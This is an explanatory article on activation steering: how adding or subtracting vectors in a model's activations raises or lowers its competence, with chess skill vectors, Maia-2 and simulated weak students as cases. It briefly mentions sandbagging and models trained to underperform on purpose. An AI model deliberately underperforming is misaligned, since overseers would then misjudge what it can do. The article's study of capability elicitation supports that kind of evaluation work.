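# Raising and lowering a language model's competence by changing its internal activations

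## How activations are steered and how competence is scored

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. Activation steering changes the model's behavior by editing some of these values as the model runs, without changing the trained model itself. Researchers first used it to change the topic or tone of a model's output. It can also make a model better or worse at tasks such as solving arithmetic problems or choosing chess moves. In chess, the vector that separates strong play from weak play is called a skill vector.

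### Layers, activations and the residual stream

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a language model generates text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one an integer. A lookup table turns each integer into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta used in much of the steering literature, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

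Each layer of the model computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Anything an experimenter adds after layer 13 therefore stays in the sum that layers 14 to 32 receive, unless a later layer cancels it.

Steering also relies on the empirical finding that many properties of a text, such as sentiment and truthfulness, correspond roughly to directions in activation space, with distance along a direction tracking how strongly the property is present. Braun calls this the linear representation hypothesis and considers its strong form, that all features work this way, almost certainly false for current models. Steering requires only the weak form, that some features work this way.

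### Two ways to edit an activation

Let h be the residual-stream vector at some layer and token position, and let v be a steering vector of the same length as a list. The basic edit adds a multiple of v:

h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. Its sign determines whether the steering vector v is added or subtracted, and its size determines how far the activation h moves. For example, with two numbers instead of 4,096, take h = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. Adding 2v (α = 2) gives (3.2, 0.6), and subtracting 2v (α = −2) gives (0.8, −2.6).

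The other edit overwrites one coordinate. The dot product h·v measures how far h already reaches along v, here 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. To set that coordinate to a chosen target t, when v has length 1, one computes

h' = h + (t − h·v)v

With t = 1, the correction is 0.6v and the result is (2.36, −0.52), whose coordinate along v is 1. The part of h perpendicular to v does not change. Setting t = 0 removes the part of h along v.

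Adding 2v raises every activation's coordinate along v by 2, whereas overwriting with t = 1 sets that coordinate to 1 whatever it was before. For another token with h = (0, 3), the coordinate is 2.4, so addition raises it to 4.4 and overwriting lowers it to 1. Both edits also change the length of h. In the first example, addition increased it from about 2.24 to 3.26, and a later layer may handle an unusually long vector badly. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) therefore compares adding a fixed vector with an edit that rotates h to a target score and then restores its original length.

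An experimenter must also choose the layer, the token positions and the strength. Published strengths are hard to compare because some groups scale the steering vector v to length 1 before multiplying it by the strength, while others keep its raw length. A strength of 15 in one paper may therefore change the activations less than a strength of 1 in another.

### Where the vector comes from

The simplest way to get a steering vector is to take a difference of means. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. It needs only one pair of prompts and avoids the optimisation that earlier work used to find steering vectors. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted one set from the other, and added the scaled difference while the model processed another prompt.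 When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. In December 2023, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* averaged the difference over many pairs, which gives a cleaner estimate of the direction. In Braun's replication, each pair consists of the same question with two different answer letters filled in. One such question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Averaging 250 of these activation differences at the answer letter gives a vector for short-sighted choice. To get a vector for competence, one would contrast examples of good and bad performance instead.

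A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from activations. It learns a direction w such that h·w is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The experimenter then uses w as the steering vector.

The third source is training. The experimenter freezes the model, adds a vector, and adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the model assigns more probability to the desired responses. Reinforcement learning can also train the vector, using a reward for correct answers instead of sample responses. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), training a vector at a single layer recovered a substantial part of the reasoning gain from full fine-tuning, and this worked for many different layers.

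The fourth comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns, without labelled examples, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Another language model, or less often a person, then labels each direction based on the texts on which it is active. Steering with one of these directions, called a feature, means adding it to the activation or fixing its value in the sum.

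*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these sources on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts. It separately tested how well a direction detects a concept in a text and whether steering puts the concept into the model's answers while keeping them fluent and relevant.

| Source | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
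| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained on desired responses | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting, for comparison | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does, but steers less than half as well. A direction that works for detecting a property therefore may not work for changing it. The ranking of the methods deserves less weight, because Wu and colleagues attribute part of the sparse autoencoders' poor results to shallow feature labels, and because inserting a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer is a different task from improving the answer.

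### Steering beside prompting, fine-tuning and weight edits

A prompt also changes a model's activations, but it can produce only the states that some text produces. Turner and colleagues give the example of a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may have the machinery for eloquent mathematics but no prompt that activates both parts, whereas a vector might. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that persist from one run to the next, by further training on examples or rewards. A weight edit changes selected weights directly. Steering leaves the weights alone, so the operator can vary its strength from one request to the next, restrict it to certain tokens, or switch it off. Steering and weight editing can overlap, because a constant vector added at every position is arithmetically the same as a bias term, and an operator could save it into the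 model permanently. Steering also requires access to the model's internals. The developer, the host and anyone who has downloaded open weights have that access, but a customer who only sends text through an interface ordinarily does not. Steering is not the strongest of these methods in general, as the last row of the table shows.

### Capability, displayed performance and elicitation

Turner and colleagues begin by observing that asking a model to think step by step raises its scores on many benchmarks, although the request contains no information about the task. The model was therefore already able to do better. Displayed performance is the score a model gets under one particular prompt, setting and intervention. Capability is what the model can do under the best available way of drawing it out. Elicitation is any method that brings displayed performance closer to capability, and Turner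 and colleagues call the remaining gap an "elicitation overhang".

Capability is not directly observable. The highest score found so far is a lower bound on it, and a better method may raise that bound. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) estimate capability by fine-tuning a model on correct answers and treating its resulting score as the model "applying its full capabilities to the task". This is a sensible ceiling, though the score may include some ability that the fine-tuning taught rather than elicited.

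Raising and lowering a score support different conclusions. If steering raises a score on new questions, the steered system can do at least that well, but the vector may have either drawn out an existing ability or added a new one. A vector averaged from the model's own activations can add little new knowledge, though a trained vector can add more. If steering lowers a score, the model performs worse but may be just as capable as before, since removing the vector restores the old score. A model can also score below its ability without being steered if it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

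### Scoring a change in competence

Competence is measured as accuracy on a set of questions, or win rate in a game, with and without the vector. The questions must be held out, meaning they were not used to build the vector or to choose its layer and strength. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept. Because the best of 14 noisy scores looks good by luck alone, they picked the strength on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) also splits its 100 items in half, and has the model always take its most probable next token so that sampling noise cannot explain a difference between runs. A run with α = 0 goes through the same software as a further check. Braun reviews evidence that even a vector with a positive average effect can push a sizeable share of individual inputs the wrong way.

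A large enough vector in any direction disturbs a network, so experimenters repeat the test with a random vector of the same length. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, raised the mathematics scores of two models with learned vectors. When they used random vectors of the same length instead, the scores fell below those of the unsteered models. A gain that random vectors don't reproduce depends on the direction. The control matters even more for losses, because random vectors cause them too. A vector meant to remove a skill has to lower the score more than a random one does, or lower it while sparing other skills.

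However, vectors built for unrelated tasks are a harder and more informative control than random vectors. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested alternative vectors of equal length in two settings. Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task, while Qwen also responded to several other structured directions. The effective vectors were 26 times the median natural change in activation between the two conditions in Llama and 77 times in Qwen, and steering at the natural size did little. So a successful vector need not recreate the state in which the model does the task unaided.

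A steering vector can have a larger effect than random vectors and still change the wrong thing, such as the model's preference for certain answer letters. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a vector from questions on which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", and fixed everything about it before testing. With the letters unchanged, it moved the models' preference toward the intended meaning by 4.63 units of log-likelihood, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the movement toward the intended meaning was −0.33, while the movement toward the old letters was still 3.00, which suggests that the vector largely represented letters. On another dataset, of moral judgments about actions, the effect followed meaning more than letters, so the problem is not universal. But any claim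 about competence based on multiple-choice scores needs a test with the letters reassigned.

The output must also remain coherent. Wu and colleagues had a language model grade each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the target concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. They combined the grades using a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero. Relevance fell steadily as steering strength rose for every method they tried. Other common checks are perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text, and scores on unrelated benchmarks. They matter most when the aim is to lower performance, because a model that produces gibberish fails a chemistry exam even if steering has done nothing specific to chemistry, and it fails every other exam too.

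To compare gains across models and tasks, researchers often report the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (steered − low) / (high − low)

Burns and colleagues introduced the ratio for strong models trained by weak ones and called it "performance gap recovered". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula in their terms. In steering work, the low score is usually the unsteered model's, and the high score is that of a reference such as a fine-tuned version. In one case from Venhoff and colleagues, a base model solved 69.5% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the steered model 95.5%, and a version trained for reasoning 97.2%. Steering therefore recovered 26.0 of the 27.7 percentage points between the base model and the reasoning-trained version, or about 94% of the gap.

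The percentage is informative only alongside the three scores used to compute it. It is negative when steering hurts and exceeds 100% when the steered model beats the reference. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026), which uses the same formula for a different kind of activation edit, describes a worse problem, which is that tiny changes in score produce enormous percentages when high and low are close together. The results of Venhoff and colleagues show a mild form of this. Their smallest model rose from 27.3% to 36.2% on a set of harder problems, against a reference of 36.6%, so a gain of 8.9 points recovered 95% of its gap. The largest model in the same group rose from 65.7% to 80.6% on a similar set, against a reference of 95.9%, so a gain of 14.9 points recovered only 49%.

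## A skill vector in a chess-playing language model

Chess makes competence easy to measure because a model can be scored against a fixed opponent without a human judge. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) built a skill vector for a small language model, then added it to make the model play better and subtracted it to make the model play worse.

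He trained two models from scratch, one with 8 layers and 25 million weights, the other with 16 layers and 50 million. The training data were 16 million human games from Lichess, written in standard chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models learned only to predict the next character, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The larger model still makes legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the contents of 99.6% of the board's squares from its activations. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model does not simply replay memorised games.

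### Why predicting moves involves estimating skill

The Elo system gives each chess player a rating based on past results. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so a program that predicts human moves does better if it can tell which kind of player it is watching. If r stands for the level of the players, the best available prediction is

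P(next move | game so far) = Σ P(r | game so far) × P(next move | game so far, r)

with the sum running over all levels. Take some invented numbers. In a certain position, weak players leave their queen undefended 30% of the time and strong players 2% of the time, and half of the games are of each kind. A model that ignores skill does best by giving the mistake a probability of 16%. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, which here averages about 0.44. A model that knows the players' level predicts 30% or 2% as appropriate and has an average penalty of about 0.35. Training therefore favours any internal computation that estimates the players' level from their earlier moves.

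As a side effect of the same training, the model plays roughly at the level it infers from the game so far, even if it could play better, because the software uses its predictions as moves. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), an essay on language models as imitators of the people who wrote their training text, illustrates the general idea with a toy encyclopedia written by three kinds of author with different beliefs. A small network learned to predict the articles, and a linear classifier could then identify the kind of author from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy.

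Programming offers a closer parallel. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, a model that writes computer programs, produced more bugs when its prompt contained buggy code, even when it was told to write correct code. Its results after good code showed that it could do better. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes this to imitation, since buggy code in the training data tends to precede more buggy code. Larger models wrote better code overall, but they also showed a wider gap between their results after good code and after buggy code.

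### Reading skill from the activations

To test whether the chess models estimate skill, Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. Most games involve players rated between 1550 and 1900, so a constant guess near the middle of that range would also do fairly well, and the comparison is weak evidence that the models estimate skill.

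He then gave the probe the easier task of separating players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe classified 90.5% correctly in the trained 16-layer model and 69.3% in an untrained one. For the 8-layer models, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%. An untrained network scores well above 50% because its random weights still pass on some information about the text. Training added about 20 percentage points. The test leaves out players between 1550 and 2050, where most of the games lie, so it shows that the model distinguishes clearly weak players from strong ones, but much less about how it represents typical players.

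In an earlier post on the project, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), he also warned that the probe might detect something merely correlated with skill, such as a preference for certain openings. Probing alone cannot rule this out, so he then steered the models and watched them play.

### Building and applying the vector

To compute the skill vector, Karvonen ran each model on 2,000 high-skill games and 2,000 low-skill games, recorded the activations between turns 25 and 35, and at each layer subtracted the low-skill average from the high-skill average. This gave one vector of 512 numbers per layer, which he added to the residual stream at several layers. The best setting for improving play was a strength of 0.1, at layers 11 to 15 of the larger model and layers 4 to 7 of the smaller one. To weaken play, he reversed the sign, but he also used more layers and, in the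 smaller model, twice the strength, so the two interventions were not equal in size. He applied the vector to every token of the game, including the opening moves, and it was effective at all stages even though it came from the middle of games.

Steering has no effect if its strength is too low, but too much makes the model output illegal moves and random characters. Karvonen therefore checked that the steered models still made legal moves more than 98% of the time, which rules out a general collapse as the reason for a lower win rate. The check is fairly loose, however, because a model at the 98% limit would still attempt an illegal move about once every 50 moves.

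### Win rates with and without the vector

The models played Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, at its weakest setting, level 0, which Karvonen puts at roughly 1300 Elo. Each model played 5,000 games in every condition. Because the models can process only 1,023 characters, he stopped games at turn 90 and awarded a win to either side that was ahead by more than 100 centipawns, about the value of one pawn, by Stockfish's evaluation. Half of the conditions used the normal starting position, and the other half began with 20 random moves.

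| Model and starting board | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

On standard boards, adding the vector helped only slightly. Over 5,000 games, chance can move a win rate by about 1.3 points either way, so the larger model's gain of 2.7 points is probably real. But Karvonen reports the best result among the settings he tried, and choosing the best may explain part of such a small gain.

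He attributes the small gain to the training data, in which the average game was at 1,690 Elo, above the models' ability. By the Elo formula, a score of 69.6% against a 1300-rated opponent corresponds to a rating of only about 1,440. The larger model is therefore already imitating players better than itself in an ordinary game, and adding the vector cannot give it skill that it lacks. Subtracting the vector pushes the model toward worse play, which it can easily produce.

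However, in *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess transformer that sometimes played better than every player it was trained to imitate. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, which selects the model's most probable moves more often.

The vector had a much larger effect on the randomised boards, where it raised the larger model's win rate by a factor of 2.6 and the smaller model's by a factor of 2. It closed 26.5 points of the 52.9-point gap between the larger model's scores on randomised and standard boards, or 50%, and 15.6 points of the smaller model's 33.9-point gap, or 46%. The larger model's improvement is worth about 230 Elo points.

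Karvonen also tried a second vector, made by subtracting the probe's low-skill direction from its high-skill direction. On randomised boards it raised the win rates to 42.2% and 24.7%, less than the vector of averages did. In his figures the vector of averages did better only at raising win rates, although he says it was more successful in all the skill tests. Subtracting the probe's vector on standard boards lowered the win rates to 7.9% and 3.8%, below those in the table for the vector of averages.

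### Why random openings hurt the models

Before Karvonen's study, Carlini (2023) reported something similar in *Playing chess with large language models*. He gave chess puzzles to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI text model that plays respectable chess, along with the moves that had led to each position. When he replaced those moves with legal but implausible ones that reached the same position, such as giving away a queen, the model did only about half as well. Carlini suggested that the strange moves might have led the model to infer that the players were weak and imitate them, or might have made it track the pieces less accurately.

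Karvonen favours the first explanation for his own models. Good players do not make 20 random moves, so a good predictor should predict more bad moves after them. When he applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it labelled 99.4% of them low-skill. On this account, the vector works by bringing the model's estimate of the players' skill back up.

The 99.4% is weak evidence on its own. The probe was trained on ordinary human games and could output only "low" or "high", with no option for a game unlike any in its training data. The label is also a fair description of the opening moves, whether or not the model uses that information to choose its next move.

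Other work gives some support to the rival explanation, that the models handle unfamiliar positions badly. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that language models choose worse moves, and more illegal ones, as positions depart from those likely to appear in training. The rise in illegal moves is hard to explain as imitation of weak players, since the rules are the same in every position. But unfamiliarity evidently does not harm every chess model equally. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that a chess model with 270 million weights consistently chose legal moves in situations very different from its training data, and good moves in unfamiliar puzzles.

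The Codex study rejected the same rival explanation on the grounds that public code contains plenty of ordinary bugs, so buggy prompts resembled the model's training data. That argument doesn't work for the chess model, because even beginners seldom play 20 random moves, and such games must be rare on Lichess.

The gain from the vector is better evidence. At a given layer, the vector is the same 512 numbers in every game, averaged from ordinary play, so it contains no information about the particular board. If the model had lost track of where the pieces were, the vector could not supply that information. Yet it recovered about half of the lost performance, which suggests that the model had kept at least that much ability and was not using it. However, the vector may have moved the activations back into a range that later layers handle well, and so improved the model's tracking of the board.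 Running the board probes on random openings with and without the vector would test this.

Random moves can leave either side with a large advantage, but this cannot be the main cause of the drop in win rate. It would pull win rates toward 50%, whereas the smaller model's rate fell from 49.6% to 15.7%.

Karvonen gives two possible explanations for the half that the vector did not recover in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, his post on these interventions. The models may generalise poorly to such games, or they may have more ability that a less crude intervention would bring out. He does not claim to know which is correct.

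### Later work and limits

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the win-rate experiment. Most work on similar models has concerned the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used chess and Othello models to evaluate sparse autoencoders, and *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei) studied how a chess model computes the position from a list of moves.

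Other researchers give the model a rating directly, so it does not have to infer one. In Allie, the chess model of *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), the input for a player rated k is a mixture of two learned vectors, one for 500 Elo and one for 3000:

e(k) = γ e(weak) + (1 − γ) e(strong), with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

Raising the rating by 250 points therefore adds one tenth of the difference between the strong and weak vectors. Steering uses the same arithmetic, but here the designers built the direction into the input and trained the model to use it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines Maia-2, which also takes the rating as an input.

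Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this kind of control to study where in the Maia-3 network skill has its effect. Maia-3 has 8 layers, each with 16 attention heads, which bring in information from other squares. Litman removed the heads one at a time and measured how much the model's score for a given move changed. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 layers for knight moves that attack king and queen at once, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for similar attacks by other pieces. Karvonen's probes had read skill best at the last layer and the board somewhat earlier, so he suggested that his models work out the board and some candidate moves in parallel with the players' skill, and that the skill estimate influences the choice of move in the final layers.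 In Maia-3, a higher rating also changes which layers matter for a move. Maia-3 differs from Karvonen's models in design and training, so this finding may not apply to them.

Karvonen's evidence comes from two very small models, one game and one weak opponent. He did not search the layers and strengths exhaustively, so other settings may raise or lower skill more. He also compared the vector only with no vector, not with a random one of the same length, so the evidence that it lowers skill is weaker than the evidence for the large gains on randomised boards. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a stricter design for steering chess concepts in another network. Strengths are selected the same way for random vectors as for real ones, and the scores come from held-out positions.

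Karvonen's models were also trained only on prediction. Developers of chat models add training that rewards good answers, and Karvonen notes that GPT-3 answered nonsense questions with nonsense but these models no longer do. If a model already tends to answer well even when the context is poor, a skill vector may have less hidden ability to recover.

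## Lacking knowledge and failing to use it

Karvonen's skill vector restored about half of the performance his chess model lost after random openings, which suggests that the model had ability it was not using. A model that performs like a novice may represent the relevant knowledge less well in its activations, or it may represent the knowledge well but use it too little in producing its answer. Jiao and colleagues tested these two explanations on Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make.

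### Why a test score cannot tell them apart

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cannot name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model may never have learned that the answer is Oasis. Another model may fail on the same question but answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig, so it has the fact but cannot retrieve it in the other direction. Both models score zero on a test that contains only the first question.

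Just before a model chooses its next token, it gives every token a number called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, describe errors in terms of a margin:

margin = logit of the right answer − logit of its strongest rival

The right answer comes first only if the margin, its logit minus the strongest rival's, is positive. If the rival's logit is 5, a right answer at 4.8 and one at −3 each count as one error on the test. The margin separates these two cases, but we cannot tell from it whether the model failed to work out the answer or worked it out in an earlier layer and then gave it too little weight at the end.

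A model can also have a fact in its weights and fail to bring it into its activations in response to a particular prompt.

### What Maia-2 represents at different ratings

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained Maia-2, which has 23.3 million weights, on 169 million human games. It sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and has a learned vector for each category. A convolutional network turns the board into features without using the rating. Two transformer blocks then process these features, and the rating vectors change which features each block attends to. An output layer shared by all ratings turns the result into a logit for each move. An experimenter can therefore change only the rating while keeping the weights and the board the same.

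Jiao and colleagues collected 1,147,280 positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, finds the best move at some higher rating, and keeps choosing it at every rating above that. They count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

They then defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Of these, 128 concern single squares, such as whether the player to move has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, open files and threats to the king or queen. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rating move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rating move did not.

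Jiao and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every concept, rating and transformer block to tell whether the concept was present. Half of the examples contained the concept, so guessing would score 50%. Mean accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. A concept's accuracy varied little across ratings, with an average standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. Separate probes could all be accurate even if the model represented a concept differently at different ratings, so they also applied probes from one rating to activations from another. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

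These results are evidence that Maia-2 still represents the concepts when it imitates a weak player, though much of this stability is expected from its design. The convolutional network processes the board before the rating enters, and the later blocks add to its features without erasing them. Tang and colleagues also trained Maia-2 to predict the legal moves from the same final activations that it uses to choose a move, which rewards keeping basic information about the pieces at every rating.

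More demanding knowledge does seem to vary with rating. When Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2, they could detect whether a player had two bishops, or could capture the opponent's queen, about equally well at all ratings. But their probes recovered Stockfish's evaluation better at higher ratings. So the first explanation may be partly right for judgments about which side has the better position. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the 172 concepts leave out long-term judgment and planning several moves ahead, so results on those concepts do not settle this.

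### Recovering the better move

To test whether low-rating activations contain enough information to find the best move, Jiao and colleagues intervened in two ways.

In the first, they retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the model's weights. They made a separate copy of the layer for each of 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, trained it to give the best move from the activations at all 11 ratings, and tested it on new positions. They left everything before the output layer unchanged, so the retraining could not change what the activations represented.

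In the second, they left the weights alone and amplified sparse autoencoder features. They trained the autoencoder on the output of the feed-forward part of the second block, which gave them 16,384 features, and ranked these by how well they separated positions with a concept from positions without it. On a new position, they multiplied up to 20 of the top features by a factor between 2 and 20, converted the result back into activations, and let the model finish its computation. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

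The table gives the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move.

| Rating imitated | No intervention | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
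| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

With the unmodified model's 89.4% in the top band as the high reference score, amplifying concept features recovered 38% of the gap in the lowest band, and retraining the output layer recovered 91%. At ratings where the unmodified model had not yet found the best move, it blundered 52.5% of the time. Amplifying the features reduced this to 32.1%, and retraining the output layer to 8.0%.

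Feature steering changes the activations, so Jiao and colleagues checked them again with the original probes. Accuracy rose by 0.86 percentage points on average, within the one-point margin they had set for treating accuracy before and after steering as equal. They conclude that steering changed how the model used the concepts but left its knowledge of them practically unchanged. But probe accuracy measures how often the probe classifies correctly, not how strong the signal is. A concept's signal could be weaker at low ratings and still be easy to detect. Amplifying the concept's features strengthens that signal, but if a probe is already 96% accurate, its accuracy has little room to rise.

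### How far the inference goes

A probe can decode a concept from the activations even if the model does not use it. Steering showed that the concept's features can influence the choice of move, because amplifying them improved the moves far more than amplifying random features did. This does not show that the original blunders happened because the model failed to use those features. Jiao and colleagues say that their interventions show what can be recovered, not where the rating takes effect in the unmodified model. The output layer receives no separate information about the rating, so the difference between strong and weak play must begin in the transformer blocks.

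Jiao and colleagues taught the retrained layers the right moves, so those layers may have supplied knowledge the model lacked. An experiment by Ruscio and Thompson shows why this matters. In eight language models, they edited the final activations to give the right answer as much support as it typically has when the model succeeds. The first token of the right answer then ranked first in 83% to 92% of the failures. It did so in most cases even when their probes had been unable to read the answer before the edit. Because the experimenters had put the right answer into the edit, its success is weak evidence that the model already had that answer.

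The test of Maia-2's retrained layers was harder because the positions were new, so the layers had to find the best move from the activations. Jiao and colleagues also trained a set of layers on activations from only the highest rating and tested them at all the others. In the lowest rating band, these layers chose the best move 80.0% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the layers trained on every rating. The retrained layers therefore did not depend on learning a special way to decode low-rating activations.

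Training did help the layers in another way, because Jiao and colleagues kept only positions in which the best move dealt with the concept being trained. A layer trained on threats to a piece on e4 could learn to favour moves that save that piece, without weighing the threat against everything else on the board as a real player must. When Jiao and colleagues tested the layers on positions chosen for other concepts, the layers did worse than the original model in every band except the lowest. They take this as evidence that retraining had not simply produced a stronger player. The results also mean that low-rating activations contain enough information to find the best move once a layer has learned what to look for, which is a weaker claim than that the model knew the best move all along.

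The choice of positions also limits the result. Studying why a lower rating makes Maia-2 play worse requires positions where the rating makes a difference. This excludes every position that Maia-2 gets wrong at all ratings, where it may lack the knowledge. Tang and colleagues found a lasting switch from a worse move to the best one in only about 22% of the positions they sampled. The study therefore does not show how much weak play in general comes from unused knowledge. The 14.4% is also not Maia-2's ordinary accuracy at low ratings, because the positions were selected so that it gets all of them wrong in the lower of that band's two rating categories.

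Maia-2 is not a text model, and Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way. Maia-2 processes the board before it receives the rating, but a language model receives an instruction to act like a beginner as ordinary text, usually before the question. The instruction can affect every layer, so the model might never compute the right answer.

### A text model asked to play a weak student

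Developers of teaching software use language models as simulated students to try out exam questions or let new teachers practise. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that this creates a "competence paradox" because a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so its imitation of a novice may still rely on expert knowledge. For a simulation to be valid, they say, the model should make the same mistake wherever the supposed misunderstanding applies, give explanations that follow from that misunderstanding, and perform at the student's level on everything else. Their argument is conceptual and they ran no experiments, but other groups have measured how well models imitate students.

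Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 questions from a national assessment of American schoolchildren and placed the models on the students' scale, where the average student is at the 50th percentile. When they told o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to answer mathematics questions as an average fourth-grader, its score fell only from the 98.9th percentile to the 98.3rd. On fourth-grade reading, the same kind of instruction sent Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from the 98.2nd percentile to the 5.2nd. Random guessing would reach about the 4th. No combination of model and prompt matched the average student across both subjects and all grades.

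Qwen may still have been able to read the passages even though its score fell. One of the prompts told the models to decide whether an average student would get the question right and, if not, to choose the most likely wrong answer. To follow that instruction reliably, a model has to know which answers are wrong.

The errors may also differ from those of real students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate how hard exam questions were for students. The estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulty, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models' own right and wrong answers matched the students' difficulties even less well. Questions that were hard for people were often easy for the models, even when the researchers told the models to act as weak students. *StudentSim* (2026) cites more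 recent measurements that found simulated students differ from real ones in how often they solve problems and in the kinds of errors they make. A model can therefore get the same low score as a student without reproducing what the student knows, so *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) proposes testing whether a prompt can suppress chosen skills and leave the others intact.

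Removing the instruction from a model prompted to play a student restores its original performance, so the model keeps its capability. This is true whether or not its activations contained the right answer while it was playing the role. *PS²* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model to make conceptual and procedural mistakes while still writing fluently. *Embracing Imperfection* (2025) warns that training on data full of errors may embed incorrect knowledge in a model. A fine-tuned student has no instruction to remove, so it is harder to tell whether its old knowledge is gone or only overridden. The same uncertainty applies to models trained to underperform on purpose.

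### A model that errs because the prompt is careless

Some prompts lower a model's performance even though they contain no instruction to perform badly. Ruscio and Thompson studied this by asking factual questions of eight language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They changed the formatting and the instruction line but kept the question the same. In each model, they found between 18 and 45 cases in which one version of the prompt produced the right answer and another did not. A right answer to one version is good evidence that the fact was in the weights.

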